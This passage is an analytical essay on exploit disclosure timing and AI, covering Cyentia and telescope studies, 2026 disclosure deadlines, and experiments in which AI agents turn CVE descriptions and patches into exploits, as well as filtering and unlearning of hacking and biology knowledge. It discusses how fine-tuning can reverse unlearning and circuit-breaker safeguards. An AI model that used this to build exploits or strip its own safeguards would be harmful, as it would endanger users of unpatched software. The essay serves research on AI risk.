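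The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6* (2020) found that customers did not fix flaws sooner when exploit code came out before the patch. The report started from the more than 18,000 CVE records published in 2019 and kept the 473 for which at least one of six data sources showed exploitation. For each flaw, it plotted how exploitation spread from the first organisation that detected it to the last, and how quickly several hundred organisations fixed it. When exploit code came out before the patch, exploitation ran 47 days earlier on average. Fixing ran slightly later, which surprised the researchers.

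The comparison also showed that most exploited flaws attract little attack traffic. For three quarters of the 473 flaws, fewer than one organisation in 11,000 detected attacks. That share reached one in a hundred for only about 6 percent of the flaws.

A year later, the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* widened the sample to almost 60,000 CVE records from 2017 to 2020 and nearly 500 organisations. The average rose from 47 days to 98. The report advises against reading much into the increase, because the two curves keep diverging and a longer observation period produces a larger average. It then tests three explanations. The first is that early exploit code makes defenders fix flaws faster, but the data contradicted this. Across 13 million machines, organisations took an average of 63 days over the first year to fix flaws whose exploit came first and 53 days to fix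 flaws whose patch came first, which is consistent with Culp's point about Code Red.

The Cyentia Institute also rejected the second explanation, that early code helps defenders notice attacks already under way, so that exploitation only appears to start sooner. Security products recognise attacks with signatures, and if published code made signatures easier to write, detections should jump on the day a signature arrives. Sensors recorded an attack on that first day for 17 percent of exploited flaws, but those first days accounted for less than 0.2 percent of all attack activity in the study. Signatures also arrived later when the exploit preceded the patch, perhaps because a surprise release leaves no time to coordinate. This left the third explanation, that early code helps attackers.

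The same report found that exploited flaws with published exploit code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. Its totals also imply that sensors recorded attacks on about 20 percent of flaws with published code and about 2.6 percent of those without, though the report does not make this comparison. However, attackers clearly do not need published code, because the researchers found none for nearly two thirds of the exploited flaws.

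An internet telescope is a set of computers used only to record who contacts them, so it can observe attacks outside any company's customer base. For *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) rented about 300 Amazon cloud servers at a time and replaced each one after ten minutes, which let them collect traffic at five million addresses over two years. They then ran detection signatures over the whole recording and checked by hand any matches that predated the signature. They found about 146,000 attacks on 63 newly published flaws.

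Only 39 percent of the 63 flaws had exploit information made public before the first recorded attack, compared with the 50 percent expected if events happened in random order. Attackers in this sample therefore usually attacked before an exploit was public. However, 95 percent of individual attacks came after exploit information was public, partly because that information usually appears early and the recording runs for months. The pattern is still consistent with a few capable groups attacking first and a much larger crowd following once somebody has published a method.

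In the weeks after the Log4Shell announcement, the telescope also recorded attackers using new versions of the malicious text that evaded the first detection rules, and each round of rules covered a different set of variants. Some of these variants also became public, through the updated rules and reports about them.

Pauley and colleagues missed attacks that need a reply, because their servers accepted connections but never answered. They saw only flaws that an attacker can reach over the network, and only at Amazon's addresses. They also had no data on patches, so they counted a flaw as fixed once a detection rule existed and assumed that everyone installed the rule at once. Different parts of the paper give the share of flaws with a defence in place before the first attack as 52, 54 or 56 percent. They estimate that this share would have risen to 65 percent if the companies that write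 the rules had joined the embargo. OpenAI's plan, described below, tries to do roughly this.

Most published flaws never lead to a known attack. Google counted 141 vulnerabilities exploited between January and August 2026, or 0.23 percent of those disclosed. The second Cyentia study found a much higher share, 3.7 percent, but recent flaws have had less time to attract attackers, and the two counts probably define exploitation differently.

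### How much of this is cause

The Cyentia Institute says it ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days. It ruled out two, and at least four more remain.

Early exploitation can lead researchers to publish exploit code early, rather than the other way around. When attackers are already using a zero-day, researchers often capture the attack, work out how it functions and publish code before the vendor has a patch. Exploitation was the first public event for 7 percent of the 473 flaws in the 2019 sample, which is enough to shift an average if those cases were also heavily attacked.

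A remotely exploitable bug in a widely used product also interests both the researcher who writes the PoC and the criminal who wants to break in, which fits Householder and colleagues' finding that public code clusters in certain categories of flaw. This shared interest could especially distort the 15-fold difference in attack activity. When the Cyentia Institute repeated the comparison for flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, the gap grew to nearly 30-fold, but that comparison still mixes well-known products with obscure ones.

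Researchers who publish before a patch have often given up on an unresponsive vendor, and that vendor's customers may be slow to fix flaws regardless of when the exploit is published, which could account for the ten extra days. The sensors also count attempts against targets that don't run the vulnerable software. Once code is public, security companies and curious students try it too, and their traffic looks like an attack.

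Kenna Security, which commissioned both studies, sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, so it benefits if customers believe that published exploit code is a strong warning sign. Nothing suggests that this interest influenced the numbers. The first report listed confounding as future work, but the second did little to address it.

Early exploit code very probably speeds up attacks. The mechanism is obvious, the pattern persists in both Cyentia samples, and the telescope data are at least compatible with it. The size of the effect is much less certain, and 98 days is better read as an upper guess than as an estimate. An organisation with thousands of similar findings could settle the question fairly easily by randomising how long it waits after each patch before publishing the technical details.

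The 98-day figure also has little bearing on most of the archive. In the first study, 24 percent of the exploit code for exploited flaws appeared before the patch, a share the accompanying commentary overstates as a third. The rest came out when a careful user could already have protected themselves. Nobody has therefore separately measured the immediate harm of most of the material a model can learn from in Exploit-DB or Metasploit.

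Both Cyentia reports ended by advising researchers to coordinate with the vendor and leave more time between the patch and the exploit. The second praised Project Zero for adding its 30-day delay.

### The shorter deadlines of 2026

According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Project Zero will shorten its 90-day disclosure deadline to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. It says it is doing this because language models have helped attackers find and exploit flaws faster and made it more likely that several parties will discover the same flaw.

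Anthropic's change is larger and takes effect sooner. Its Claude models have been finding thousands of flaws in open-source software, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new deadlines for every flaw the company reports on or after 1 January 2027. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* lists the old and new deadlines.

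| Anthropic's time limits, in days | Reported before 2027 | Reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of critical and high-severity flaws | 90 | 30 |
| Publication of other flaws | 90 | 45 |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 | 7 |
| Silence from a maintainer before Anthropic calls in an outside coordinator | 30 | 15 |
| Gap between a patch and full technical details | 45 | 30 |

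A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic also promises to negotiate separate timelines for flaws in critical infrastructure and flaws that only a change to an internet standard can fix. The company gives the same reason as Project Zero, which is that it increasingly sees different parties find the same flaw and so no longer expects a reported one to stay private for months. A later section examines the evidence for this.

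In practice, the deadlines have been looser than the policy. When 168 of Anthropic's findings were about to reach the 90-day limit, VulnCheck called it "the real test." When Anthropic announced the new policy, it was still withholding serious reports that had passed that limit, and it gave their maintainers 30 more days. Estimates of how fast these flaws will become public should allow for similar delays in 2027.

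Hutchins, who had opposed the Exchange PoC, thinks the new deadlines will burn out the volunteers who maintain free software. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero responds that volunteer-run projects fixed every bug her team reported to them in 2026 in under 30 days, except for one that took 31. Project Zero's reports come from experts in modest numbers, so her evidence may not apply to Anthropic's. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws. In May it had reported 1,596 and knew of patches for 97, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. The share patched doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the unpatched backlog tripled to about 4,460. Some of those unpatched reports were only days old, and some will turn out to be false alarms.

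OpenAI has no comparable deadline. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduced the company's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws it finds in other people's software. OpenAI usually publishes only after the vendor or maintainer agrees, though the policy lists exceptions. This is gentler on maintainers, but it brings back the problem that gave rise to Bugtraq, since a vendor who never agrees can keep a flaw quiet for a long time.

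Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* describes a five-stage process that OpenAI has proposed for the most serious flaws. The process came out of two months of work on vulnerabilities in PHP, a language that runs many websites. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by having AI models look for ways around it. Organisations that protect many others, such as hosting companies and firms that write firewall rules, are told next, followed by governments and then a wider circle of distributors and operators. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance.

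The telescope study supports the second stage, because including the companies that write detection rules would have put more defences in place before the first attack. However, some participants receive working PoCs, and each additional recipient is another possible source of a leak. OpenAI concedes that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability" and has asked maintainers and operators to help decide how long the secrecy should last.

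Other institutions are formalising private reporting too. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined the Linux Foundation in June 2026 to launch Akrites, a shared team that handles disclosure for critical open-source projects. Since 11 September, manufacturers selling in the European Union have had 24 hours to report a flaw that attackers are exploiting. These reports go to the authorities through a single platform and do not necessarily become public.

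### How much more becomes public, and how soon

A shorter disclosure deadline makes flaws public sooner but does little to change how many become public over the long run, because that depends on how many flaws people report. The exception is flaws that would otherwise never have become public, but a 90-day limit would also prevent vendors from hiding those.

The effect of the new rules on a single flaw depends on when it is patched. If a maintainer patches a serious flaw 20 days after Anthropic reports it, full technical details appear on day 50, compared with day 65 under the old rules. A patch that takes 60 days would have met the old 90-day limit. Under the new limit, the flaw becomes public on day 30, or day 44 with an extension, while users still have no fix. Full details follow on day 90 instead of day 105. A flaw that nobody patches becomes public two months sooner.

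The 60-day case is the most worrying because it turns an otherwise ordinary coordinated disclosure into publication before a patch. Cyentia found that attackers gained ground and defenders gained nothing in a similar situation, although it studied the early release of exploit code and Anthropic would be releasing a description. Only 12 percent of reported flaws have patches, so the case may be common unless the deadline makes maintainers work faster. Arora and colleagues give some reason to hope it will, but their study, like Schneier's account of why publicity works, is about companies. Volunteer maintainers with no customers or public relations staff have fewer ways to respond to pressure.

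Anthropic reported about 3,490 flaws between 22 May and 2 November, or 21 a day. If it kept up that pace, and every flaw were serious and stayed private until its deadline, about 1,900 flaws would be private at any time under a 90-day limit and about 640 under a 30-day limit. Switching from 90 days to 30 would therefore cause a one-time release of roughly 1,300 flaws two months early, after which the daily flow would return to 21.

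Anthropic's disclosures would run at about double their normal rate for two months, until 31 March 2027, because deadlines under the old and new rules would overlap. For example, a flaw reported on 2 November 2026 under the old rules reaches its deadline on 31 January 2027, the same day as a serious flaw reported on 1 January under the new rules.

The true figure is probably lower than 1,300 because less serious flaws get 45 days, some maintainers will ask for extensions, and some patches will come out before the deadline. The policy also excludes AI findings that no human has reviewed. Of the 5,087 flaws reported so far, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without a check by an outside security firm. If all of those fell outside the policy, the figure would drop below 500.

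Anthropic will mostly publish descriptions of flaws. When the disclosure window closes, it reveals a finding's identifier, the project and the type of bug. Until then, its public ledger shows little more than a hash, a digital fingerprint that proves the finding existed without revealing it. If outsiders wrote public exploits for these flaws at the 2.6 percent rate that Tenable measured, 1,300 flaws would yield about 34 exploits in total, while VulnCheck's reviewers see dozens of PoC uploads every day. However, descriptions and patches are becoming more useful on their own as models learn to build exploits from them, which the next section examines.

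Shortening the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 makes little difference to pretraining. If a model has a knowledge cutoff of 1 March, its training data could include flaws reported up to 1 December under a 90-day limit, and up to the end of January under a 30-day limit. The extra material is tiny compared with three decades of archives, and the training data of a model trained a few months later would include it under either rule. A model that can search the web gains more from a shorter deadline, because it can use a disclosure on the day it appears. Among attackers, shorter deadlines will therefore mostly help those who look up new disclosures.

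Embargoed details may also reach models before any disclosure deadline. In May 2026 a contributor to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) noted that maintainers now use language models to write fixes and advisories for flaws that are still secret. He assumed that the services train on users' prompts, and asked whether short embargoes would reduce the risk of another user getting the flaw from the model. Policies on training with prompts differ between services and types of account. Where a service does train on them, a short embargo should help a good deal, because developers need weeks or months to train and release a new model. By then a flaw under a 30-day limit would normally be public.

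## Experiments that give models published exploit knowledge

Shorter disclosure deadlines and larger exploit archives matter to AI only to the extent that models can use the material. Some researchers test this by giving a model public information, such as a CVE description, during a task and comparing the result with the same model's attempt without it. Others train a model on public material and compare it with the version that lacks that training.

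Withholding information at run time is a cleaner experiment than further training because the model doesn't change, so any difference in success comes from the information. But the model has already learned from the archives in pretraining, so a small difference could mean either that the information doesn't help or that the model already knew it. Further training shows what extra material adds to that existing knowledge. It also gives the model practice at running commands and reading their output, and most studies can't separate the effect of this practice from that of security knowledge. To find out how well a model would hack if it had never seen an exploit, researchers have to remove its knowledge of exploits, which neither experiment does.

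### What a CVE description adds

The best known result comes from Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They tested an agent, a program that lets a model use tools over many steps, on 15 known vulnerabilities in open-source software. The agent, built from GPT-4 and 91 lines of code, exploited 13 of the 15 within five attempts when given the CVE description, but only one without it. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none even with the description.

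The CVE description must have helped GPT-4 with more than finding the flaw. Without it, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of the five. The gap between 87 percent success with the description and 7 percent without it is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that models are good at exploiting flaws and bad at finding them. The agent could also search the web, and a CVE description makes a good search query, so some of the 87 percent may reflect the value of published exploits and write-ups. Single attempts worked 40 percent of the time and cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per success.

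A year later, the description appeared to help little. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested three agent systems running GPT-4o on 40 critical flaws in web applications, with and without the description from the National Vulnerability Database. The paper gives different scores in its abstract and its results section. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which tabulates results on the benchmark over time, puts the best original rates at 10 percent (four flaws) without the description and 12.5 percent (five flaws) with it.

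Part of the reason is how CVE-Bench counts success. An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals, such as logging in as the administrator or reading a protected table, by any route. An agent without a description can look for the easiest way in, and one of the three systems, AutoGPT, did better without the description than with it. In a payroll program, it got in through the login form instead of the page named in the CVE record. The scores are also shaky because auditors later found faults in the benchmark's design. The CyberEvolver team used a corrected version.

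Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, ran the largest comparison, on 1,507 flaws from the OSS-Fuzz archive. The model has to write an input that triggers the flaw, and it receives one of four amounts of information:

- the program's source code alone
- the source code and a description of the flaw
- the same, plus a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed
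- all of that, plus the patch and the repaired code

GPT-4.1 triggered the intended flaw in 3.5 percent of cases with the source code alone and in 9.4 percent with the description. The descriptions more than doubled the success rate even though the median description is 24 words long and the median program has 387,491 lines of code. However, these descriptions are more informative than many in the CVE list. The team made them by having GPT-4.1 rewrite the developers' notes on each fix, after discarding notes with too little information about the flaw or its location. A CVE record that gives only a product name and a type of flaw would presumably help less.

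CyberGym's scoring also exaggerates the value of a description, whereas CVE-Bench's hides it. In CyberGym, a model given just the source code succeeds only if it triggers the one flaw under test, although many attackers would find another flaw just as useful. While trying to reproduce known flaws, the models accidentally triggered several that nobody had reported. The threefold rise from the description is therefore a fair measure for an attacker who needs one particular flaw, but too high for one who can use any flaw.

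These scores are now out of date. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model in CyberGym's main comparison, reached 17.9 percent with the description, while Anthropic reported about 83 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. A model this strong probably needs descriptions much less to find flaws, since the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has reported to maintainers had no public description. Newer tests rely less on descriptions. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which has 920 tasks, requires the model to find the flaw itself before triggering and patching it. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench without a description or source code.

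### From an advisory and a patch to an exploit

*CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the networking company Cisco, measured what the rest of the public record adds to the CVE description. Seventeen models drafted exploits at six levels of information, starting with the description and then adding the CVE number, metadata from the National Vulnerability Database, security advisories from GitHub and finally related material on GitHub. Scores rose substantially when the database's metadata was added and then levelled off. In April 2026 NIST stopped promising this metadata for every record, which may make obscure flaws slightly harder for models to exploit, as well as harder for administrators to manage.

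In the Cisco study, GPT-5.2 compared each draft exploit with a reference exploit from Exploit-DB and scored it out of 26, but nobody ran the drafts. On remote code execution, flaws that let an attacker run code over a network, OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 16.96, followed by GPT-5.2 itself with 16.12. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 14.37. GPT-5.2 may favor the style of other OpenAI models, and a draft can look right without working.

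A patch contains more information than any advisory. In CyberGym, GPT-4.1 did far better when given the stack trace or the patch than with the description alone. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses only the description setting, on the grounds that the trace and the patch leak parts of the solution. That makes sense for a test of reasoning, but an attacker can use what the patch leaks, because an open-source patch is public from the day it ships and many users take weeks to install it.

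In 2008, David Brumley and colleagues automated the creation of exploits from patches by comparing programs before and after a fix. Those methods required expertise in program analysis and worked on narrow classes of flaw. Language models have made the process cheaper and more general. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah et al., 2025) describes CVE-Genie, a system of cooperating agents that collects the public material on a CVE, rebuilds the vulnerable software, writes an exploit and checks that it works. It succeeded on 428 of 841 recent CVEs (51 percent), at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE.

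Exploit development has also become faster. In August 2025, the Israeli researchers Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet said that their system turned new CVEs into working exploits in 10 to 15 minutes, for about a dollar each. It read the advisory and the patch, then tested its exploit on both the vulnerable and patched versions. Weiss and Khayet chose the flaws, so their result shows what is possible but not how often the system works. On ExploitGym's harder targets, all of Mythos Preview's successes came within two hours, but it started with an input that already triggered the flaw, which gave it a bigger head start than a patch would.

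Costs depend heavily on the target. Chen and colleagues note that when Anthropic worked with Mozilla on Firefox, several hundred runs cost about $4,000 and produced only two working exploits. That is $2,000 per exploit, hundreds of times CVE-Genie's average. Many CVEs concern small web applications or code libraries, where a successful attack may be a single well-chosen request. A browser exploit has to get through several layers of defence, and the patch doesn't show how to do that. This is why so few models given the patch got past the browser's security boundary in Lee and Brumley's tests.

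These results make the delay in publishing technical details look weak for simple flaws in open-source software. Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch before it publishes the full details, so that users have time to update, but an attacker with a capable model can start work on such a flaw when the patch appears. The delay still protects users against attackers who need the details, which probably includes nearly all attackers for hard targets such as browsers.

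### Training on write-ups and exploits

Four studies trained models on public material and reported their results in enough detail to compare. *Cyber-Zero* and a study by Zhuo and colleagues used contest write-ups in different ways. Chen and colleagues used exploits from Exploit-DB. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, on contest challenges to see how dangerous an attacker could make it.

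| Study | Model | Training material | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cyber-Zero* | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 9,464 simulated trajectories | 13.3% | 23.2% |
| *Cyber-Zero* | Qwen3, 32 billion | the same | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3, 32 billion | 486 recorded trajectories | 22.0% | 31.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, remote code execution | Qwen3, 8 billion | exploits for over 4,500 CVEs | 6.58 of 26 | 9.38 of 26 |
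| Chen and colleagues, path traversal | the same | the same | 13.53 of 26 | 10.18 of 26 |
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss, about 120 billion | practice on 264 challenges | not comparable | no clear gain |

The percentages are the share of 323 contest challenges that the model solved in one attempt. The challenges come from three benchmarks, one at high-school level, one at university level and one from professional contests.

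Cyber-Zero started from 6,188 write-ups covering 543 contests. Write-ups describe a solution but do not record a session at a computer, so Cyber-Zero used two copies of a language model to simulate one. One copy played the contestant and saw only the challenge. The other played the computer and invented plausible output for each command. It could read the write-up and gave small hints when the contestant got stuck. Cyber-Zero kept only the sessions that ended with the correct flag. These sessions include wrong turns and recoveries, which the write-ups often leave out.

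After training on these, the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 65.9 to 82.4 percent on the high-school challenges, from 4.7 to 13.5 percent on the university ones, and from 5 to 17.5 percent (two to seven out of 40) on the professional ones. The training data excluded write-ups from the contests used in the benchmarks, so the model had to apply what it had learned to new challenges.

Zhuo and colleagues got most of the same gain from one twentieth as many trajectories. Their trajectories came from models attacking running challenges, so the computer's responses were real. Real data may be better for training. Alternatively, a few hundred examples may be enough to teach a model how to work as an agent, and that skill may account for most of the improvement in both studies.

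Another Cyber-Zero result supports this second explanation. A 7-billion-parameter coding model solved none of the 91 high-school challenges before training and 46.2 percent afterwards. The model very likely knew some basic cryptography and web security beforehand. It probably failed at first because it could not issue commands in the format that the agent software expected, and the training fixed that. Comparing it with a model trained on equally long sessions unrelated to security would help test this.

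A small amount of data can substantially improve a small model. Cipher, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on 300 write-ups from the practice site Hack The Box, matched a general model ten times its size, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

The Cisco study is the only one of the four that trained a model on exploits. Chen and colleagues took exploits from Exploit-DB and had a stronger model rewrite each one, filling gaps and adding the reasoning behind it. Training on the rewritten exploits raised the small Qwen3 model's score on remote code execution by 43 percent. But the score covers much more than effectiveness. Accurate targeting of the flaw improved from 0.77 to only 1.03 out of 5, and reproducibility from 1.04 to 1.76 out of 5. Together they accounted for about a third of the gain. Almost another third came from safety, meaning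 that the exploit avoids damaging the system it runs on, which matters for a researcher's PoC but is of little interest to a criminal.

The same training lowered the score by a quarter on path traversal, in which an attacker reads files outside the folder that a program is supposed to serve. The score fell even though path traversal was the third most common type of flaw in the training set, with 234 cases. Chen and colleagues suspect that path traversal attacks follow simple patterns that a model can memorise, while longer reasoning helps with remote code execution. If so, training on long, elaborate reasoning may have weakened a skill that the model already had.

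OpenAI's experiment was the most expensive and the least successful. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with good infrastructure and a computing budget of over a million dollars. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train gpt-oss on high-school, university and uncategorised contest challenges, and gave it a command line and a web browser. They blocked every site they could find that held solutions. On professional-level challenges, the trained model did slightly better than before, but within the margin of error, and it stayed below o3. On five simulated networks, where it had to chain several steps into a full attack, it solved nothing without hints, and every other model they tested there also scored zero.

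Researchers also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, and tried having the model choose the best of several next steps. No method added more than four percentage points. Most failures had little to do with security, as when the model ran out of time, mishandled its tools, ignored hints or abandoned promising approaches. The browser helped in only 4 percent of cases when solution sites were blocked.

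OpenAI was deciding whether to release gpt-oss, and a small gain made the release easier to defend. I still expect the result to be roughly right because it fits the other studies. The Qwen models had little training as agents and gained a lot from contest data, while gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent and gained almost nothing. But 264 contest puzzles are a small sample of offensive work, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data included no real zero-days. The experiment does not rule out a larger effect from training environments on the scale of Xiaomi's, with tens of thousands of real flaws.

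### When a model has already seen the answer

A model that has memorised an exploit can pass a test without being able to attack anything new. This problem, called contamination, affects every score in this section because the tests use public flaws and challenges.

*Good News for Script Kiddies?* (Jin, Fu and Li, 2025) tested five models on five exercises from SEED Labs, a public collection of security lessons. The models received the original programs and copies that had the same flaws but used numbered labels in place of function and variable names. Some models solved the originals for two types of flaw, but none solved any of the renamed versions. Dolphin Mistral, a small model without trained refusals, did best on the originals and made far more mistakes on the copies, so Jin, Fu and Li suspect that its training data included the exercises.

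Memory is only one explanation, because good names also tell a reader what code is for, and a person would find the renamed programs harder too. Giving the functions equally informative new names would separate the two effects. The study is also small and its models date from 2024, so it is better evidence that a risk exists than of how large it is.

Contest challenges seem especially prone to contamination. According to He and colleagues, the 2026 benchmark CTFusion detected 71 cases in which models relied on memorised material, and success fell by 29 percent without them. Contestants publish full solutions, often including the flag, so a model can answer correctly by remembering one short string.

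CyberGym has much less of this problem. Wang and colleagues compared flaws that became public before each model's knowledge cutoff with flaws that became public afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9 percent of the older flaws and 12.5 percent of the newer ones. GPT-5 and o4-mini also did about equally well on both. GPT-4.1 was the exception, reproducing 9.7 percent of the older flaws and 5.6 percent of the newer ones, but that gap could be chance. It reproduced eight of the 142 newer flaws, compared with about 14 if it had matched its rate on the older ones. A test this small could miss a modest effect.

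Results without the description also suggest that GPT-4.1 was not recalling specific flaws. It triggered five of those 142 newer flaws from the source code alone, or 3.5 percent, the same as its rate across the whole benchmark. If it had been relying on recall, it should have done better on the older ones. It probably had no solutions to memorise, because OSS-Fuzz flaws usually leave behind a patch and a brief note, and nobody writes up how to trigger them.

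Comparing a model's performance on flaws from before and after its training cutoff tests only whether it benefits from having seen a particular flaw, though the results are often taken to mean that training data doesn't matter. A flaw from after the cutoff may still be of a type that appears thousands of times in Exploit-DB, in a program whose earlier flaws are all on record. Fang's agent solved nine of the 11 vulnerabilities that appeared after GPT-4's cutoff, and most were familiar kinds of website flaw. Success on new flaws shows that the model learned something general, but not whether it learned that from exploits, ordinary code or textbooks.

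### What each kind of material is worth

A short description of a flaw helps most when a model is too weak to find the flaw itself. Such descriptions tripled GPT-4.1's success on CyberGym and may have helped GPT-4 even more. For the strongest models of 2026, they are probably most useful for choosing targets, because they identify the vulnerable product and versions. As training data, they teach vocabulary but help very little with later flaws.

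Giving a model a patch at run time helps it more than giving it a description of the flaw, because the patch shows where the flaw is in the code and what causes it. With a patch, many current models can trigger a crash, and for simple software they can often produce a working exploit within minutes or hours. For browsers, most of the work of building an exploit remains after the crash. Withholding patches is not a sensible option, because users of open-source software need them.

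A finished exploit gives an attacker nearly everything needed to attack the flaw it was written for, and an attacker with Metasploit can use it without a model. Benchmark designers therefore try to keep published exploits away from the models they test, which leaves little evidence about how far an exploit for one flaw helps with another. The Cisco result comes closest to answering this. One small model got better at one type of attack and worse at another, according to a judge that never ran the code.

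Worked solutions have the best evidence of a lasting effect. They help as hints, and training on them raised the scores of open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters by about 10 points. Much of that gain may come from general practice at working step by step, which developers can supply from other sources, and the gain seems to disappear in models that have already had such practice. Withholding write-ups and recorded attempts would limit small open models more than withholding CVE records, but thousands of write-ups are already online, and Cyber-Zero needed only those and a simulated computer.

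## Experiments that take exploit knowledge out of models

Researchers can study how well a model would hack without the public archives by filtering exploit material out of its training data, or by trying to make a trained model forget it, which is called unlearning. The strongest results come from biology and medicine. For hacking, there are a few unlearning studies, which score models on quiz questions, and apparently no published filtering studies.

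### How filters choose what to remove

A filter has to sort hundreds of millions of documents, so it usually starts with a test that takes little compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues started with a word list, which they built by having a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects that matter for biological weapons. Documents with fewer than two of those terms, about 92 percent of the total, went straight into the training data.

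A classifier, a small model that sorts texts into categories, can then check the rest. The team trained theirs on 198,184 labelled documents so that it could let through an ordinary biology text that happened to contain two of the listed words. It scores each document, and the developer picks the cut-off. A stricter cut-off catches more dangerous text but also removes more harmless text. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the main training run's computing.

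For the first 500 billion tokens of training, the team filtered with the word list alone and dropped every document it flagged, 8.4 percent of the total. They used the classifier only for the final 50 billion tokens, and only in one of their two filters.

When only one paragraph of a document is dangerous, dropping the whole document also discards harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford labelled individual tokens instead. Their classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They tried two ways of handling the flagged tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads them as context but is not trained to predict them. Removal does the same masking and also replaces the tokens with a blank marker, so the model never sees them.

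### How unlearning differs

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, worked on the model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally as it reads. They recorded the activations for a prompt that called the model a novice at some topic, such as penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission). They then subtracted the activations for a prompt that called it an expert. The difference, h, stands roughly for not knowing the topic. Finally, they adjusted the model's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

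‖new(dangerous text) − (old(dangerous text) + c·h)‖² + α·‖new(ordinary text) − old(ordinary text)‖²

Here "old" and "new" are the activations before and after the change. The first term pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards those of a novice. The second keeps its activations on ordinary text where they were, and c and α set the strength of these two effects. RMU, a later version of the method, pushes activations on dangerous text towards a random direction instead.

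Unlearning seems to leave much of the knowledge in the model's weights. In a November 2025 update to their report, Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the unlearning.

### Results in biology and medicine

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without filtering and tested them on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of Li and colleagues' multiple-choice benchmark. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss of general knowledge.

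The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the same biology documents for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. It soon failed even when the team fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia articles, which did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

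The filter's word list came from the same collection of papers that Li's team had used to write the exam questions, so it matched the test more closely than a developer's filter would in practice. O'Brien and colleagues also stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50 percent on the exam, which left all of their models weaker than other open models of that size.

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered data. Their largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. With whole-document filtering, the difference was about 30 times. Both figures grew with model size.

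The 7,000-fold figure measures prediction error on medical text, which is what the filter interferes with. It doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times the computing to restore the knowledge. The other tests are easier to interpret. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and an AI judge found the token-filtered model's answers to common health questions ten to twenty times less correct than the unfiltered model's. The filtered models' scores fell slightly on biology but not on other sciences or the humanities.

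Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning it took to undo each method at the largest model size. Undoing RMU took a thirteenth as many tokens as undoing token removal. Document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, far less than its tenfold advantage over other safeguards in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies differ in subject, model size and safeguards, so it is unclear which difference matters most. The tenfold figure comes from biology and may not apply to hacking.

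These results may also not hold for today's leading models, which are far larger than the ones tested. The slowdown grew with model size in these experiments, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses, or from a handful placed in its prompt.

### Unlearning hacking knowledge

WMDP-Cyber, the hacking part of the 2024 benchmark, has questions on four stages of an attack: gathering information about the target, finding a flaw and building an exploit, launching it, and keeping control afterwards. Some are about Metasploit, and a few involve writing very simple exploits. Li and colleagues collected related documents from GitHub to represent the knowledge the model should forget.

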